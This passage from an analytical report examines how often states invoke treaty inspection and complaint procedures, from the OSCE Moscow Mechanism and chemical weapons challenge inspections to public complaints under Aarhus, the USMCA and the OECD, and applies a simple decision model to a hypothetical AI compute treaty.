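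The report became public on 12 March, 42 days after the invocation, and found that democratic standards had declined (DFWatch, 2026). Human rights experts can work this fast partly because they need less access than weapons inspectors. Laws and court rulings are usually public, and witnesses can talk to the experts from abroad.

ODIHR lists 17 uses up to and including Georgia. A further invocation on 14 May 2026, over Russia's treatment of Ukrainian children, brings the total to 18. Two of these were by states that wanted experts to look at their own laws, Estonia in 1992 and Moldova in 1993. Use has been very uneven:

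| Period | Times invoked |
|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 5 |
| 2000–2017 | 2 |
| 2018–May 2026 | 11 |

Poor relations seem to have increased use of this mechanism, the opposite of their effect on New START. The increase began before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, with cases on Chechnya in 2018 and Belarus in 2020, but nine of the 18 uses have come since the invasion. *How the OSCE helps collect evidence of potential war crimes in Ukraine* (Stephanie Liechtenstein, 2023) explains that states turned to the mechanism because disagreements with Russia had blocked almost everything that needed consensus.

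Six of those nine cases concern Russia's conduct in the war itself, and in these the invoking states avoided the problem of access. After consulting Ukraine, they invoked paragraph 8 (UK government, *Joint statement on the invocation of the OSCE Moscow Mechanism*, 2026), which covers missions a state has agreed to host. Ukraine therefore acted as the host, and it chose all three experts for the May 2026 mission (ODIHR, *Ukraine appoints three experts following the invocation of the OSCE Moscow Mechanism*, 2026). The experts presented their findings on 9 July, eight weeks after the invocation (ODIHR, *Experts present Moscow Mechanism report on Ukrainian children to OSCE Permanent Council*, 2026).

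This makes the procedure easy to use against Russia but limits what the experts can find. They can interview people in Ukraine, but they can't visit a school or camp in Russia. Russia can also object that its opponent picked the investigators. A mission that does depend on the accused state can fail completely, as one on Serbia and Montenegro did in 1993 because the Yugoslav government would not cooperate.

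The UN Secretary-General can also investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons at the request of any UN member, without a vote, but the host country has to let the team in. In March 2013 Syria itself requested an investigation of an attack near Aleppo, which it blamed on rebels. Britain and France asked the UN to look at other incidents. The Secretary-General announced an investigation within days, but negotiations over access kept the team out until 18 August.

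Three days later, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area a short drive from the team's Damascus hotel. The inspectors reached the area within a week and took samples from victims and rocket fragments. In September they confirmed that sarin had been used, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had used it. They could gather such good evidence mainly because they happened to be in Damascus already.

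### Quotas, stop votes and approval votes

Suppose that 20 members of the test ban treaty's 51-member council support an inspection, five oppose it and 26 abstain. The request fails because it is ten votes short of the 30 it needs. Under the chemical weapons treaty's rule, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, so this one would proceed because its opponents would be 34 votes short.

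A stop vote makes it easier to start an investigation, whether or not the accusation is well founded. Russia's 2022 complaint is an example. Most of the Security Council abstained, so the proposal would have failed even without a veto. Under a three-quarters stop vote with no vetoes, blocking the investigation would have taken 12 votes, and only three members voted against it. Russia would have got its commission even though most governments didn't find the accusation convincing.

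The chemical weapons treaty has the easiest voting rule but has never had a challenge inspection, so an easy rule does not guarantee use. The Moscow Mechanism shows that governments will make formal accusations when no vote is needed, at least when they act in large groups and the experts can work without the accused state's help. The accusers also take less risk with its missions because they do not have to name a building where the evidence should be.

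Quotas have the best record by far, but they can't replace challenge inspections. The INF and New START visits were reciprocal, went to known sites and involved no accusation, so neither government had much reason to leave its quota unused. State A could use a quota to visit State B's declared data centres every year and still have no right to enter the hot building it saw on satellite images. Routine visits might get states used to inspectors, but the American and Russian experience suggests that this doesn't survive a serious breakdown in relations.

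### The Uppsala dataset

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 it invited about 60 arms control specialists and students to spend two days searching the database for lessons for AI. Two write-ups from the event analyse the same 99 compliance mechanisms, which are the treaties' separate arrangements for checking compliance.

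In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) found 13 mechanisms with a challenge function. Institutional bodies, such as the IAEA or a treaty's own secretariat, run nine of these (69%) but only 21% of all the mechanisms. About nine of the 21 institutional mechanisms include a challenge function, compared with four of the 78 in which states inspect each other. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters when relations are adversarial.

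The other write-up, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), focuses on who does the inspecting. In two-party treaties, the parties inspect each other in 95% of the mechanisms. In treaties with more parties, institutions do the inspecting in 47% of the mechanisms, and they use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other do. But all ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means and all seven bans on concealment are in two-party treaties.

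These figures describe what treaties allow, so a challenge procedure that has never been invoked counts as much as one that states invoke every year. This is a serious limitation here because the institutions with the strongest challenge powers, the OPCW and the IAEA, have hardly used them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also claim that states do not invoke challenge inspections when the violator has a great-power patron. That may well be right, but the evidence would have to come from historical cases, since the coding does not record invocations.

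The sample of thirteen mechanisms is also small, so classifying two of the nine institutional ones differently would lower the share from 69% to 54%. Mechanisms in the same treaty are not independent, because the same negotiators usually wrote them as a package. Institutions may run most challenge procedures only because both are more common in treaties with many parties, where a secretariat is useful for other reasons.

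The two write-ups even differ on how many treaties, dating from 1959 to 2015, the 99 mechanisms come from. Chennery and colleagues give 31, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues give 33. The larger figure may include two treaties without any coded mechanism. The difference would not change the count of 13, but the data need checking before anyone uses them to compare treaties.

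## What decides whether a state invokes a procedure?

Governments readily use quota visits and the Moscow Mechanism, but they hardly ever request challenge inspections. A simple model helps explain when a government would think a challenge inspection worthwhile.

### The accuser's choice

Suppose that a government suspects another of breaking a treaty and has the right to request an inspection. Its decision depends on five things:

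- q, the chance that the inspectors find proof
- G, the gain to the accuser if they do, such as wider support for sanctions
- L, the loss if they find nothing
- K, the diplomatic cost of making the request, whatever the inspectors find
- V, the value of the best alternative, which might be private talks, sanctions or doing nothing.

The government invokes the procedure if qG − (1 − q)L − K is greater than V.

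The numbers here are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If the accuser is 70% sure of a violation, and inspectors would find proof of a real violation 60% of the time, q is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. If G is 100, L is 40 and K is 10, the inspection is worth (0.42 × 100) − (0.58 × 40) − 10 = 8.8. That is better than doing nothing, but a government with an alternative worth 15 will not request an inspection unless q is above about 0.46, which means being about 77% sure of the violation.

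A quota of routine inspections could change the government's decision even if the inspectors were no better at their job. Nobody expects much from a routine visit, so finding nothing is less embarrassing, and the government accuses nobody by requesting one. If L falls to 10 and K to 2, the inspection is worth 42 − 5.8 − 2 = 34.2, and the government would go ahead even if q were only 0.25. This assumes that the quota covers the suspected site. The INF and New START quotas did not cover sites that neither side had ever declared, so q would have been zero for a hidden site.

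The model leaves out the possibility that the accused state refuses an inspection. A refusal can also help the accuser, even though the accuser doesn't learn what is at the site. North Korea's refusal in 1993 was enough for the IAEA's board to find it non-compliant.

### Reasons for not asking

Researchers and officials have offered six main reasons why governments do not request inspections. The table shows how each could change the baseline value of 8.8 and how good the evidence for that reason is.

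| Reason | Invented change | Value of the inspection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a false clean bill | L rises from 40 to 60 | −2.8 | Officials' worry documented; effect on requests asserted |
| Exposure of intelligence | K rises from 10 to 20 | −1.2 | Documented for nuclear cases |
| Retaliation | K rises from 10 to 16 | 2.8 | Counter-accusations documented; effect on requests asserted |
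| A powerful ally behind the accused | G falls from 100 to 70 | −3.8 | Asserted |
| Cheaper substitutes | V rises from 5 to 15 | 8.8, now less than V | Documented |
| Loss of habit | K rises from 10 to 25 | −6.2 | Asserted |

A false clean bill is a report of no violation when the state is cheating. Masahiko Asada, in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), thought this would be especially damaging for a country like the United States, which might want to act alone against the suspect. Acting alone is harder to justify after inspectors have found nothing. In the model, the accuser loses L after a failed inspection, and its alternatives also become less valuable.

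Asada's evidence comes from the treaty negotiations, in which the United States strongly opposed letting the OPCW's governing bodies determine whether a violation had occurred. The final text says only that the Executive Council shall "address" any concerns. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official whom Greengarden quotes, had a similar worry about Syria. If the OPCW went in and found nothing, she said, Russia would have "ammunition to discredit the organization's efforts".

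So American officials worried that inspectors might wrongly clear a state, but neither example shows that this worry stopped a particular request. The bombing of Barzah, where inspectors had already found nothing wrong, suggests that the harm from such a finding is sometimes tolerable.

The claim that states hold back to protect their intelligence sources is better documented. Tucker's 2002 workshop used a fictional example in which the United States suspected a foreign chemical plant. The US evidence was a plant worker's conversation with an American paediatrician, an intercepted phone call between two managers, and infrared images of unusual work at night. Quoting the call in a request would have revealed the wiretap, and describing the worker's conversation might have endangered the worker.

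*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that states often want to reveal violations but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods. It says an international organisation can help if it can analyse secret information and act on it without publishing it. The study used new data on intelligence disclosures and all known cases of nuclear proliferation. According to a summary of its findings, states shared more intelligence once the IAEA could protect it better, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also thought that sharing had become more common, particularly during the IAEA's investigation of Iran, although it remained controversial.

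The increase in sharing is the more convincing result, because many other things could have reduced the number of undeclared facilities. More sharing does not seem to have led to another special inspection like the one the IAEA demanded in North Korea.

Sharing intelligence can also raise q, since inspectors who know which building to search are more likely to find something. Suppose handing over the full file would raise q from 0.42 to 0.6 but add 25 to K by exposing sources. The inspection would be worth 9, hardly more than before. If the organisation could protect the file well enough that K rose by only 5, the inspection would be worth 29 and the government would ask for it.

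The chemical weapons treaty offers a little of this protection. The accuser's observer can brief the inspectors in confidence, so the request itself need not contain everything. Some of the intelligence on Iran is also public by now. FDD's *Countering Iran’s Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026) draws together American and Israeli disclosures about the alleged programme. FDD is a think tank pressing for allied action, so its accusations need care, but the disclosures make secrecy a weaker explanation for American inaction. (Israel has not joined the treaty and cannot request an inspection.)

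An accuser might even keep quiet about a violation it could prove. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicity can weaken a set of rules by showing how common cheating is and making it look more threatening to other states, so governments that understand this publicise violations selectively. That would reduce G, but it does not explain why the United States openly accused Iran and still did not request an inspection.

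Iran could realistically have retaliated if the United States had requested an inspection. At the treaty's first review conference in 2003, the United States accused Iran of stockpiling several kinds of chemical agent. As Asada recounts, Iran denied this and accused the United States of violating the treaty, partly through its legislation. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty gives no such right. If Iran had requested an inspection in return, the United States would have had to accept it or break the treaty.

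Tucker's April 2001 article, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, says the United States was badly placed to complain about Iran's compliance because it had declared its own chemical industry sites three years late. Tucker wanted the president to promise not to use the 1998 law, and wanted officials to prepare to host an inspection. He wrote that the reasons the United States had not requested an inspection remained "unclear", and he introduced both possible explanations, intelligence and retaliation, with "perhaps". Later authors have often repeated these explanations with more confidence than he did.

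The claim that a powerful ally protects the accused has the least evidence behind it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues use it to argue for automatic triggers, but publish no analysis supporting it. The claim can't be tested on the chemical weapons treaty, because there are no requests to compare. States invoked the Moscow Mechanism over Belarus in 2020 even though it is a close Russian ally, and they have invoked it repeatedly over Russia itself.

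A patron probably matters more after investigators have reported. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have imposed sanctions on Syria for using chemical weapons. The veto made proof less useful to Syria's accusers, which could discourage them from requesting an inspection even though no patron can veto the inspection itself.

Governments have used substitutes for formal procedures. Bolton told Brugger, in *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, that the United States had made "effective use" of private consultations and had carried out several visits at other states' invitation. Robert Mathews, one of the treaty's drafters, writes in Thakur and Haru's volume that several parties had settled their concerns through clarification requests. In Syria, governments used other investigations and missile strikes.

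This record cannot show why governments preferred the substitutes. They may have thought the substitutes were better, or they may have thought a challenge inspection had too many drawbacks and accepted a weaker option. Invited visits work only when the suspected state is willing to cooperate, so they are a poor alternative in the hardest cases.

Tucker's explanation, loss of habit, could explain why states stay silent but not why they were silent at first, because the treaty was only four years old when he proposed it in 2001 and no state had ever formed the habit. The revival of the Moscow Mechanism since 2018 also counts against a strong version of the claim, because it shows that a procedure can recover from long neglect.

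Bolton himself gave a seventh reason in February 2002, when he told Brugger that the OPCW was badly managed and that it would be "risky to put a big burden" on it. In the model, a weak inspectorate lowers q. Another American official said that the government had already identified "some candidates" for inspection, so it seems to have seriously considered requesting one.

Bolton may have been sincere, because the OPCW did have a leadership crisis in 2002. His explanation was also convenient, since it blamed the inspectors. But it does not explain why the United States made no request the following year. By the 2003 review conference, the OPCW had a new Director-General. The United States accused Iran and named Sudan as a concern, but it still did not request an inspection.

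### Could an unused procedure still deter violations?

A procedure that nobody uses may still be working if fear of an inspection stops states from cheating. Asada considers deterrence the main purpose of challenge inspections, and argues that they deter only if they are possible at any time and have a real chance of detecting a violation. He thinks the chemical weapons treaty meets the first condition well, because an inspection goes ahead unless there is a vote to stop it. He is less sure about detection because the treaty allows delays and managed access, though traces of chemical weapons production are hard to remove.

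Both conditions concern the treaty's rules, but a potential violator also has to believe that someone will make the request. Game theorists study this kind of problem using inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to make sure that someone obeys rules they have an incentive to break (von Stengel 2014). Researchers have applied these games to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion.

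In a simple model of inspection, the stable outcome is a mixture of occasional inspections and occasional cheating. If the inspector never inspected, the other side would gain by cheating. Constant inspections would stop the cheating, but the inspector would then be wasting money and would be tempted to stop inspecting.

A challenge procedure differs because the accuser can wait for signs of a violation. Suppose that State B would gain 20 from an undetected violation and lose 80 if inspectors caught it. State B will comply only if it thinks its chance of getting caught is above 20%, because 20 ÷ (20 + 80) = 0.2. To catch State B, three things have to happen:

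- another state notices something suspicious (say, a 50% chance)
- that state then requests an inspection
- the inspectors find proof (60%, as before).

If the other state always makes a request when it suspects cheating, the chance of getting caught is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, and State B complies. If it makes a request only half the time, the chance falls to 15% and State B cheats. The threat deters State B only if the other state makes a request more than two-thirds of the time it suspects cheating.

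So deterrence can work even if no inspections have taken place. If states expect suspicion to lead to a request, they comply, and their neighbours find little to be suspicious about. Deterrence depends on how often governments act when they do have suspicions, and outsiders can get some idea of this from how often public accusations are followed by requests. A government that had watched the United States repeatedly accuse Iran without requesting an inspection would probably put the chance of a request far below two-thirds.

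Accusers cannot easily fix this by promising to be tougher. If deterrence works, most suspicions will be mistaken. That lowers q, so a government following the model will stay silent. Other governments can work this out, which makes the threat less believable.

Game theorists avoid the problem by having the inspector announce a strategy in advance and commit to it, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected side will then obey the rules, even where false alarms are possible. An inspectorate that must make a fixed number of visits a year can commit itself in this way, but a government with the right to request a challenge inspection can always decide not to use it because the timing is bad for a dispute.

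Some evidence supports deterrence. After years of denials, India and South Korea declared chemical weapons stockpiles under the treaty, and Tucker reported in 2001 that both had begun destroying them. They may have feared that inspectors would find an undeclared stockpile, though they may also have wanted to get rid of the weapons or to be members in good standing. Carnegie and Carson's finding on undeclared nuclear facilities also offers some support, since a better-informed inspectorate should make cheating riskier.

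But according to Mathews, some of those involved in the negotiations expected in 1992 that parties would make at least three or four requests a year early on. They did not expect the procedure to deter violations without being used.

Better evidence could separate deterrence from disuse, because the two explanations predict different things.

| Evidence | If the procedure deters | If it has fallen into disuse |
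|---|---|---|
| Public accusations | Few, or soon followed by a request | Repeated, with no request |
| Suspected violators' records | Officials dropped or reduced projects for fear of an inspection | Officials paid little attention to the risk |
| Accusers' records | Officials decided that their suspicions were wrong | Officials still believed them but thought a request too costly |
| Other states' behaviour after a first request | Little change | Corrected declarations, as the threat becomes believable |

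For the chemical weapons treaty, outsiders can now see only the public accusations, which suggest that states don't use the procedure. Syria's records might help, since the new authorities have been cooperating with the OPCW. The American files on the "candidates" of 2002 could be even more useful, because they might show what drawbacks officials saw in requesting an inspection. But a government that gave up a weapons project may have feared sanctions or air strikes more than inspectors, so its restraint would not by itself show that the procedure had worked.

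### State A's decision

State A could accuse State B of failing to declare a data centre, or of using it to train a model above the treaty's compute limit. The second accusation is more serious but harder to prove. The two requests compare as follows, again with invented numbers and with L still at 40 and K at 10.

| | Undeclared data centre | Training above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| How sure State A is | 80% | 50% |
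| Chance that inspectors could prove it, if true | 90% | 40% |
| q | 0.72 | 0.2 |
| G | 60 | 100 |
| Value of the request | 22 | −22 |

If State A's best alternative is worth 15, it should accuse State B only of hiding a data centre. State A would gain less from proving this, but the inspectors will probably find the data centre.

The margin is narrow, however. If State A has advanced AI laboratories of its own, State B could ask to inspect one in return, which could expose trade secrets. Adding 8 to K for this risk would reduce the value of the request to 14, and State A would stay silent. The states with the best intelligence on foreign data centres probably include those with the most valuable laboratories, so the governments best able to make an accusation may also have the most to lose from retaliation.

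State A could pass its images to a state without an AI industry, which would have less to fear from a return inspection but might still worry about losing trade or investment from State B. State A could also give the images to the treaty's secretariat, if the secretariat could keep them secret and start an inspection itself. Carnegie and Carson's research suggests that this would encourage sharing, but the IAEA's experience suggests that the head of an international organisation might be reluctant to start an inspection.

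State A's alternatives could also be worth much more than 15. If State B depends on imported chips and State A controls the supply, State A might prefer to threaten to cut off the chips. That threat could even deter State B from building the data centre, in which case the inspection procedure would go unused without having achieved anything.

If a quota let State A choose a few undeclared buildings for inspectors to visit each year, without giving a reason, the first accusation would be unnecessary. With L at 10 and K at 2, a visit to look for an undeclared data centre would be worth 38.4, but a visit to look for evidence of the training run would be worth only 10, still less than the alternative. To make the visit for training evidence worthwhile, inspectors would have to be able to prove a real violation about half the time, instead of 40%.

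## Are procedures used more when people outside government can start them?

When a treaty lets both governments and private complainants start cases, private complainants start nearly all of them. Under the Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty, members of the public have filed roughly 230 complaints since 2004, while governments have rarely complained about each other. Other procedures open to the public are also used often, though not all of them allow such a direct comparison.

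| Procedure | Cases started by governments | Cases started by others | Time taken | Strongest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee | Two in a case-law collection covering 2004–2025 | About 230 by 2026, judging by case numbers | Five to seven years to a finding in two cases against the EU | A decision by the parties that a member has broken the treaty |
| UN human rights committees | Three in 2018, the first ever | 1,587 complaints awaiting review in October 2019 | Often years | Non-binding findings |
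| USMCA labour mechanism | About 40 by the United States, none by Mexico | None directly; unions and others petition a government | About a month to a formal request; roughly 6 to 16 months to a repair plan in four cases | Penalties or import bans on a factory's goods |
| OECD National Contact Points | Not designed for disputes between governments | 120 in 2025 | 29 months on average | Public recommendations to a company |

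### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 the American political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz asked why Congress seemed to put so little effort into supervising federal agencies. They distinguished two kinds of supervision. In "police patrol" supervision, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" supervision, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and it steps in when someone does complain.

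McCubbins and Schwartz thought politicians would usually prefer fire alarms to patrols. Patrols spend much of their time examining officials who have done nothing wrong, and because they check only a sample, they can easily miss the violations that voters care about. With a fire alarm, the complainants do most of the searching at their own expense.

Routine treaty inspections work like police patrols, and challenge inspections work like fire alarms that only governments can pull. Governments have reasons not to request a challenge inspection, such as protecting their intelligence sources and avoiding retaliation. Those reasons matter little to a car worker sacked for joining a union. She wants her job back, already knows what happened in the factory and has no trade relationship to protect. If a government complained on her behalf, she would get most of the benefit, but the government would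 face the diplomatic consequences.

A worker who brings a complaint may lack the time or legal help to put a case together, and her employer could punish her colleagues. Procedures that people outside government can start therefore tend to work best for those who belong to an organisation, such as a union.

### The Aarhus Convention

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives the public rights to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and challenge those decisions in court. It has 48 parties, mostly in Europe and Central Asia, and a Compliance Committee of volunteer legal experts. The United Nations' *Annotated provisional agenda for the eighty-eighth meeting* (2025) lists the ways a case can reach the committee. A party can complain about another party or report its own problems, the secretariat can refer a case, and any member of the public can send a "communication".

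*Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) summarises almost 100 cases that began with a communication from the public and two that began with a government. It covers only findings that added something new to the law, so it is not a full count. Case numbers give a better idea of the total. A 2026 complaint about an electricity substation in the Outer Hebrides is number 230, according to *Fresh Aarhus Challenges*, a blog post by Landmark Chambers, a group of English barristers.

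The imbalance appeared early. The committee's report of one meeting (UNECE, 2007) records no new complaints from governments and no referrals from the secretariat. At the time, the committee was finishing its findings on a complaint from the public about Albania.

Both complaints by governments were about a neighbouring country's building project. Romania complained in 2004 about a shipping canal that Ukraine was building in the Danube delta, and a Ukrainian environmental group also complained about it. In March 2015 Lithuania complained that it had too little information about a nuclear power plant at Astravyets in Belarus, according to Lithuania Tribune's *Belarus building N-plant without public consent, parties to Aarhus convention admit*. Lithuania was in much the same position as a worried resident, because the plant is about 50 kilometres from Vilnius.

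A dispute over state aid shows how a public complaint proceeds. State aid is public money for companies, which the European Commission has to approve. In 2015 two environmental groups, Oekobuero and GLOBAL 2000, complained that the public had no way to challenge the Commission when it approved aid that broke EU environmental law.

The committee first decides whether a complaint is admissible. It rejects complaints that are anonymous, abusive or manifestly unreasonable, and considers whether the complainant could have gone to a domestic court instead. According to Landmark Chambers' *A cornucopia of Aarhus news*, the committee has found 35% of complaints from the public inadmissible or closed them without findings. If it accepts a complaint, the accused party has up to five months to respond. The committee then works mainly from documents and hearings, because it can gather information on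 a party's territory only with that party's consent.

In the state aid case, the committee issued its findings on 17 March 2021 and recommended that the EU change its law to let the public challenge state aid decisions. Such findings become binding once the Meeting of the Parties endorses them, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025). In October 2021 the parties agreed by consensus to postpone the decision on endorsement to their next regular meeting, four years later.

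The EU was in a strong position because it can cast 27 of the 48 votes. If the parties can't reach consensus, a decision needs a three-quarters majority, so 13 votes can block it. Even so, the Commission analysed its options in 2023, in *On the findings adopted by the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*, and on 12 May 2025 it changed its rules so that the public could ask it to review its own state aid decisions. The two groups had waited ten years for this right. The committee's draft report concluded that the EU had done what it recommended.

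Another complaint has taken even longer. In October 2013 a group opposed to wind farms objected to how the Commission had consulted the public on a list of 248 energy projects. The committee took seven years to reach its findings, which the parties endorsed in 2021. In 2025 the committee still thought the EU had not fully complied, although the Commission pointed to open meetings and other improvements.

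### UN human rights complaints

The UN's convention against racial discrimination is a useful comparison because its rules make complaints easier for governments than for individuals. Any state that has joined can complain about any other, but an individual can complain only about a state that has separately agreed to allow it. Individual complaints became possible in 1982. No government complained until 2018, 49 years after the treaty took effect.

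States filed three complaints that year, the first by one state against another under any UN human rights treaty. Qatar filed one against Saudi Arabia and one against the United Arab Emirates, which were both blockading it, and Palestine filed one against Israel. Relations in all three cases were already so bad that a formal complaint could do little further damage.

Individuals have sent UN committees more complaints than the committees can handle. ISHR, a Geneva organisation that supports human rights defenders, counted 1,587 complaints awaiting review at the end of October 2019. It also reported that the Human Rights Committee had recently adopted an average of 130 final decisions, and the Committee against Torture an average of 57. If those are yearly figures, the two committees would need more than eight years to clear the backlog, even with no new complaints. Other committees also decide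 cases, so this is only a rough estimate.

Money is part of the problem. ISHR's *At a crossroads* (2026) argues that the UN's funding formula pays for more meeting time, although the committees most need specialised staff to prepare cases. The formula also counts only cases that the UN has registered. At a 2026 event reported by UPR Info (2026), a Swiss official said cancelled sessions and delays to individual complaints were undermining the committees' work.

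### Labour complaints under the USMCA

The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) has a Rapid Response Labor Mechanism for individual workplaces where an employer may be denying workers the right to organise and bargain collectively. Unions, businesses and others can petition the American government to invoke the mechanism, but only a government can do so. The U.S. Department of Labor also offers a hotline for confidential tips (*The USMCA*).

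The union at Latex Occidental, a balloon factory in Guadalajara, filed a petition on 16 March 2026. A committee led by the US Trade Representative and the Secretary of Labor considered it. On 16 April, 31 days after the filing, the United States asked Mexico to review the factory (USTR, 2026). It also suspended the final customs accounting on the factory's goods, which allows it to charge more duty on them later. The United States acted after 32 days in the case of Faurecia, a car parts maker, according to USTR's *United States Seeks Mexico’s Review of Alleged Denial of Workers’ Rights* (2026), and after 30 days on a petition about a Newmont mine, as USTR reported in June.

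Mexico then has ten days to say whether it will carry out a review, and 45 days from the request to finish one. If both governments agree that the employer has denied workers their rights, they negotiate a repair plan. If they disagree, a panel of independent labour experts can check the workplace. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026) says a finding against the employer can lead to tariffs or penalties on its goods, and sometimes to an import ban for repeat offenders.

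These later steps take longer. In February 2026 the two governments announced repair plans for four workplaces, according to Wallace (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Unions had filed the petitions between October 2024 and July 2025, roughly 6 to 16 months earlier. At another car parts factory, ThyssenKrupp, the United States declared the matter resolved in March 2026 and resumed the customs accounting (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026). The same month a panel found a "severe" denial of rights at the Camino Rojo mine (USTR, 2026).

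The United States has invoked the mechanism about 40 times, and six of those cases went to a panel. Opportimes' *The United States increases surveillance of labor reform in Mexico* (2025) counts 37 cases in total, rising from two in 2021 to 13 in 2024, with six more by August 2025. American Economic Liberties Project's *First comprehensive review of USMCA labor cases shows tool delivered wins* gives the same total. Use seems to have slowed since then, which can happen at any time because the American government does not have to act on a union's petition.

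Mexico has never invoked the mechanism against an American workplace. It has the formal right to do so, but only if the employer is already under an enforced order from the US labour board, so the mechanism is available to American workers only after the domestic system has acted.

The labour agreement attached to NAFTA, the USMCA's predecessor, already accepted public complaints. However, complaints about union rights could go no further than talks between ministers, because only matters such as child labour, workplace safety and minimum wages qualified for full dispute settlement. The 2020 mechanism added short deadlines and a threat to a particular factory's exports. Those changes probably account for much of its use, since people outside government could already complain.

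### Complaints about companies, including digital ones

The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies are recommendations and are not legally enforceable. Each of the 52 governments that have adopted them must run a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints about companies operating in or from its country. Complainants can live anywhere. The office decides whether to take the case, then offers mediation and publishes a final statement. It can recommend changes, and some offices also rule on whether the company followed the guidelines.

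National Contact Points, the offices that handle complaints about companies under the OECD's guidelines, received 120 complaints in 2025, more than twice the previous record of 58, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026). Individuals filed 71% of them. The OECD thinks its members' publicity work may have contributed to the increase. AI tools might have contributed too, though the OECD does not suggest this. The EU's Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, partly attributed a 54% rise in complaints in 2025 to people discovering the office through AI tools, according to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*. People also used these tools to write their complaints.

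Many individuals' complaints go no further than the first assessment:

| Who complained | Cases closed in 2025 | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 28 | 39% |
| Trade unions | 8 | 63% |
| NGOs | 14 | 86% |

The OECD suggests that individuals may have trouble building a case or may misunderstand what the offices can do. Either way, the right to file a complaint is less useful without help in using it.

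Technology companies are becoming more common targets of complaints. The information and communication sector, which includes social media and AI companies, accounted for 13 of the complaints in 2025, nearly twice its usual share. The OECD expects its 2026 guidance on responsible AI to affect the complaints the offices receive in future.

The closest case to AI that the OECD describes is about Uber. In April 2021 an international alliance of app-based drivers complained to the Dutch office about pay, safety and the way Uber blocked drivers from its app. Mediation never began because the two sides could not agree on its terms. In May 2025 the office found that Uber had not done enough to check whether drivers earned a living wage or to consult them. It also found that Uber's blocking of drivers fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and ways to complain. These shortcomings in blocking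 mattered especially because of the risks of algorithmic decisions and the drivers' allegations of racial bias.

This would be a useful precedent for someone like the patient whom the hospital's AI system ranked too low, because the Dutch office examined an automated system's effects on people around the world without needing another government to complain. But the office could only recommend changes, and it planned to check on Uber a year later.

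### Backlogs, weak remedies and reprisals

Across the contact points, accepted cases took an average of 29 months in 2025, twice the recommended time. Seven of the 30 accepted cases that ended that year produced an agreement. The others most often failed to do so because the company refused mediation. The contact points reported checking on their recommendations in only six cases. The company had carried out all of the recommendations in two of those cases and none in another two.

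Aarhus findings have more legal weight, but governments can still resist them. Wiglaw (2026) reports that in 2013 complainants raised a problem with the cost of some environmental court cases, which Britain had still not fixed. In 2025 the committee criticised Britain for failing to consult the public properly on draft environmental laws, and according to Solicitors Journal's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*, Britain signalled that it would refuse to endorse the findings. The parties then postponed the decision on Britain's cases. The Council of the European Union's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) reports that they also agreed to discuss changing the compliance procedure, because governments wanted more time to study findings before voting on them.

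The committee is also short of staff. Environmental groups warned in a June 2026 letter, *Call for action to address critical funding needed to support the Aarhus* (2026), that the committee would soon depend on part of one employee's time. More than half of the parties had not yet paid their voluntary contributions for the year. Martins (2026), in *Aarhus Convention*, argues that governments are deliberately withholding money to weaken a procedure that embarrasses them.

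The payment records only partly support her. Several of the 28 parties the letter lists as unpaid, including the EU, Georgia and Luxembourg, were among the best contributors in 2025, so some may just pay late. But the parties chose, at the EU's suggestion, to keep contributions voluntary when the committee already had more cases than it could handle. Whatever their motives, governments that find a busy complaints procedure uncomfortable can slow it down without changing anyone's right to complain.

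Complainants can also face reprisals. The Aarhus parties accepted that Belarus had harassed and punished people who campaigned against the Astravyets plant, and police had arrested four of them in 2012. Since then the parties have appointed a Special Rapporteur, Michel Forst, to protect people who use their rights under the treaty. He can issue a protection measure, which requires a government to stop the harassment (Barritt and Leino-Sandberg). By mid-2026 he was dealing with more than 100 complaints. He can do little in Belarus, which left the convention in 2022, according to the agenda of a side event organised by Arnika (2025), a Czech environmental group.

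### How much of this is cause and effect?

Governments and the public complain about the same obligations to the same committee, so neither the treaty's subject nor its voting rules can explain the difference in the Aarhus figures. But there are only 48 parties, compared with hundreds of millions of people who could complain, and a government may be more likely to file a case than any particular citizen. Opening a procedure to the public could increase its use simply because more people can start a case, even if their motives are no stronger than those of governments.

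Governments might also not file cases because the public is already complaining. If so, they would file more cases if public access were removed, and the comparison would overstate how much public access increases use. The racial discrimination treaty provides evidence against this, because governments did not use their own procedure between 1969 and 1982, when individuals could not complain.

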